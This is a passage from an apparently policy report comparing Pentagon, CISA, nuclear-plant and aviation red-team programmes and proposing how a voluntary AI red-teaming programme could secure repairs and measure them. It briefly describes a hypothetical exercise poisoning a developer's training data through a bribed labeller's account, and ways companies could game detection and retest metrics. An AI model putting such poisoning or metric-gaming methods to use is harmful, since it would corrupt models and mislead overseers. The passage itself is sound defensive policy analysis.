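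Repeated testing seems to have worked better. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) sends red teams into major exercises under a programme that Congress requires. In fiscal year 2023, it assessed nine combatant commands and four military services. *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, DOT&E's report on that year, found that commands "almost always" did better in later assessments. At several, defenders were more likely than in earlier years to stop red teams before they reached their objectives. Red teams that got past the outer defences still generally succeeded.

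Another possible explanation for the improvement is that the red teams had become weaker. DOT&E also reported that they had lost many of their experienced operators over several years, and it had warned in the previous year's report that staff shortages limited how well the teams could imitate foreign states. On the other hand, the office used more advanced attacks in some of the 2023 exercises, which should have made the defenders look worse. Outsiders can't tell which effect was larger, because the reports on individual commands are classified.

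The test office, DOT&E, has shrunk since Pete Hegseth ordered cuts of about half its staff in May 2025. Its report for fiscal year 2025 still described the assessment programme as active.

DOT&E's experience with cloud companies matters most for AI. The Pentagon was moving secret data and critical missions to commercial clouds, and both its main cloud contracts and recent legislation required red-team tests. Yet DOT&E reported that the department could not assess these clouds independently because it had too little access to the companies' own infrastructure. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2025) now makes the heads of the department's agencies and services responsible for including testing by an accredited red team in every cloud contract. That extends the requirement to more companies, but the requirement had already failed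 to give testers enough access to the companies' infrastructure. A contract with an AI developer would therefore need to specify which systems the red team will test and when, and let the Pentagon withhold payment if the developer kept the team out.

### CISA's tests

CISA's red team carried out the unannounced exercise mentioned earlier at a federal agency, under its SILENTSHIELD programme. CISA chose to run the test, and the agency had to make the repairs. The team got into one part of the network through a web server with a known flaw and another by sending staff deceptive emails. It then found unprotected administrator passwords and took over the agency's main Windows network. The agency's defenders did not detect the team during the covert phase.

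According to CISA's report, the red team almost immediately told its contacts at the agency it was testing that the web server was missing an update, but the agency took more than two weeks to install it. Staff then didn't investigate the server properly, so they missed an intruder who had already broken in and was still inside after the update. In the second phase, the red team worked openly with the defenders on spotting such intrusions, which probably did more good than the update.

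CISA has the legal power to test civilian federal agencies without notice and to order them to fix flaws that attackers are known to be using, usually within weeks. It has no such power over most companies. In November 2024 it published the results of a test that an infrastructure operator had asked for. The red team got in through a hidden remote-control program that an earlier outside tester had left behind. The operator's security staff had already found one of the weaknesses the team used, but its leaders misjudged the risk and decided the weakness wasn't urgent, though they had the money and authority to fix it.

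CISA can probably run fewer of these tests now. In early 2025 the Trump administration ended contracts that supplied part of CISA's red-team staff. One contractor wrote that more than 100 people had lost their work, while CISA denied that it had laid off its red team and said its operations continued. CISA has since also lost many of its own employees. It isn't clear how many tests it could run for an AI programme, or how soon it could return to an agency to check whether the repairs had worked.

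### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Many nuclear power plants are privately owned, so they are a closer match for AI developers than military networks are. A 2005 law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to hold a mock attack at each US plant at least once every three years. The attackers carry weapons that fire lasers instead of bullets and try to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor. The plant's operator knows the date in advance because a second shift of guards has to protect the plant against real attackers during the exercise.

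The commission decides in advance roughly how many attackers a plant must be able to defeat, and with what weapons and skills. It publishes a general description and keeps the details secret. This gives the owner a clear duty. If the mock attackers beat the guards, the owner can't claim the test was unreasonably hard.

If an exercise exposes a serious gap in the defences, the plant has to put temporary protection in place before the inspectors leave. The NRC can follow up with further inspections and penalties, and can ultimately shut the plant down. It sends Congress a yearly report with a secret version and a public one. The public version describes the overall results but leaves out details that an attacker could use.

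Congress set these requirements because earlier exercises had been flawed. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office found that the NRC had tested each plant only about once every eight years. Many plants had put extra guards on duty for the test, and the attackers weren't trained to fight like terrorists. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired the attackers from Wackenhut, a security firm that also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. The 2005 law required the NRC to reduce such conflicts of interest.

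A plant can pass a test against a defined threat and still lose to a larger force, and companies have reason to argue for a small threat. For AI, the coordinating agency could define the adversary as one bribed labeller with an ordinary account and 12 weeks to work, so that developers would know what they had to defend against. The agency would need to update the definition much more often than for a nuclear plant, where the fences and doors stay in the same place for decades.

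### The aviation red team

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team after a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. The team tried to get weapons and fake bombs past airport security. In October 2001, Bogdan Dzakovic, who had helped lead the team, complained to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers. He said that the team had usually succeeded and that FAA managers had ignored its findings.

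In 2003 he told the commission investigating the September 11 attacks that managers had instructed the team not to write up some results. He also testified that they had stopped it from returning to airports with especially bad failures to check whether anyone had fixed the problems. Later, he said, the FAA began warning airports when the undercover tests would take place.

The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated the claim that officials had deliberately suppressed the findings and did not substantiate it. But the Office of Special Counsel concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and thereby endangered the public. Both conclusions could be right, because a report that nobody hides can still have no effect if managers make no one responsible for acting on it.

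Repairing what the team found might not have prevented the September 11 attacks. FAA rules at the time allowed passengers to carry knives with blades under four inches, so better screening for banned weapons would not have caught these knives. But the case shows how easily a regulator can neglect a red team whose results embarrass it. Airlines and airports had to make most of the repairs, and the FAA could fine them. The red team reported to the officials whose oversight it was showing to be weak.

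### What a voluntary programme could copy

The table compares the five programmes with a voluntary AI programme that used its agreements well.

| Programme | Owner with a budget | Deadline | Retest | Reporting line outside the tested body | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible Receiver 97 | The Pentagon, for military networks only | None in the records described above | Real intruders, within months | The presidential commission | A new task force |
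| Pentagon red teams | Each command or agency | Chosen by the tested organisation | Frequent, in later exercises | Auditors, the test office and Congress | Weak |
| CISA at a federal agency | The agency | Weeks, for flaws on CISA's list | Joint work with the defenders | CISA | A public report that did not name the agency |
| Nuclear plants | The plant's operator | Before inspectors leave, for serious gaps | At least every three years | The NRC and Congress | Penalties, and ultimately closure |
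| Aviation | Airlines and airports | No effective one | Sometimes forbidden, according to Dzakovic | None that worked before 2001 | Fines, at least on paper |
| Voluntary AI programme | An executive named in the agreement | Fixed in the agreement | Agreed and paid for in advance | The coordinating agency or an outside evaluator | Limited to contracts and publicity |

The nuclear programme is the only one with all five conditions, and the aviation programme lacked most of them. Five well-known cases can't show which condition matters most, but the Pentagon's experience suggests that a retest is more effective than a plan. Audit recommendations about repairs stayed open for years, while commands that were tested repeatedly seem to have improved.

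A voluntary AI programme could have an owner, a deadline and a retest for repairs if the developer agreed to them before the exercise, when nobody knew what the red team would find. In the exercise with the marked records, the developer's training data manager could be responsible for the repairs and have a budget for them. The agreement could give her 60 days to finish and have a different red team retest in the fourth month. She would also need some control over the contractor, which has to make part of the repair. The developer could pay for the contractor's work, or stop using its data until the work was done.

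The developer could also report its progress to the coordinating agency and to a committee of its own board. An evaluator such as METR could state publicly whether the developer had met its repair deadlines, without describing the weaknesses. The agency that ran the test should not be the only one to receive the results, because the people who run a red team may also prefer not to hear its findings, as the FAA's managers did.

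Consequences for missed deadlines are the hardest to arrange. An agency can't fine a company that volunteered, and if it publicly criticises every company that misses a deadline, those with bad security will stay away. It could help if the Pentagon promised, as suggested earlier, not to declare a company a supply-chain risk over a weakness it is repairing on schedule. A company that missed its deadline would lose this protection, so it would have a reason to finish on time without any new law. But the promise would matter little to a developer that doesn't want the Pentagon's business.

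### Measuring repairs

An agency can easily count its exercises, but the count measures red-team activity rather than repairs. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, for example, reports 45 assessments in fiscal year 2021. IFP would judge its pilot by the quality of its analyses, the effectiveness of its data-poisoning attempts and the value of a pre-scheduled exercise. By those standards, the pilot would succeed if the red team poisoned every developer's model, even if no developer fixed the problem. Three other measures would track repairs better, though companies could game all of them.

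Time to detection runs from the red team's first access until a defender opens an investigation. The agency should use the median for all intrusions, including those the defenders missed, because an average of only the detected ones makes detection look faster than it was. Suppose a red team breaks in by seven routes during an 84-day test, and the defenders notice only three of the intrusions, after two, five and nine days. The average for those three is 5.3 days, but the median for all seven is more than 84 days.

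A company could shorten its detection time by tipping off the defenders, hiring a clumsy red team, or setting its alarms to go off at almost anything. Defenders could also learn to recognise a particular red team without getting better at detecting other attackers, so the Pentagon instructs organisations to destroy their lists of the team's internet addresses and technical signatures after a test. The agency should therefore change red teams between tests and record the number of false alarms along with detection time.

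The share repaired by the deadline is the number of findings fixed on time divided by the total. If a red team reports 40 findings and the company fixes the 34 minor ones on time but none of the six serious ones, the company scores 85%. It could raise the score further by splitting minor findings, persuading the red team to combine serious ones, or asking for generous deadlines.

Another way to close a finding is to "accept" the risk, which means deciding to live with it. The Pentagon's rules allow this, which is reasonable because some repairs cost more than the harm they would prevent. Accepted risks should still be counted separately from repairs, and someone outside the company should settle the list of findings and their severity before the company starts work. Even then, the percentage of findings repaired can mislead. If four routes lead to the model's weights and the company closes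 three, it scores 75%, but an attacker can still steal the weights through the fourth.

The share of weaknesses found again on retest shows whether the repairs worked, but a company could keep it low by blocking only what the first red team did. In the invented exercise, the developer could write a filter that deletes any answer ending in a random code. The filter would catch all 12 marked records on a retest but do nothing about poisoned data. The second red team should therefore try a different kind of record through another labeller's account.

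A retest also depends on the skill of the testers, which the agency could check by planting weaknesses for them to find. Even with competent testers, a small sample can miss many failed repairs. If they recheck ten repairs chosen at random from a long list and find that all ten worked, the agency can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about a quarter of all the repairs failed.

The agency should not hold the total number of findings against a developer. A developer that lets a red team into its build system and its contractors' accounts will have more findings than one that allows tests only of its chat service. If the agency ranked developers by that number, the best way for a developer to improve its rank would be to give the red team less access.
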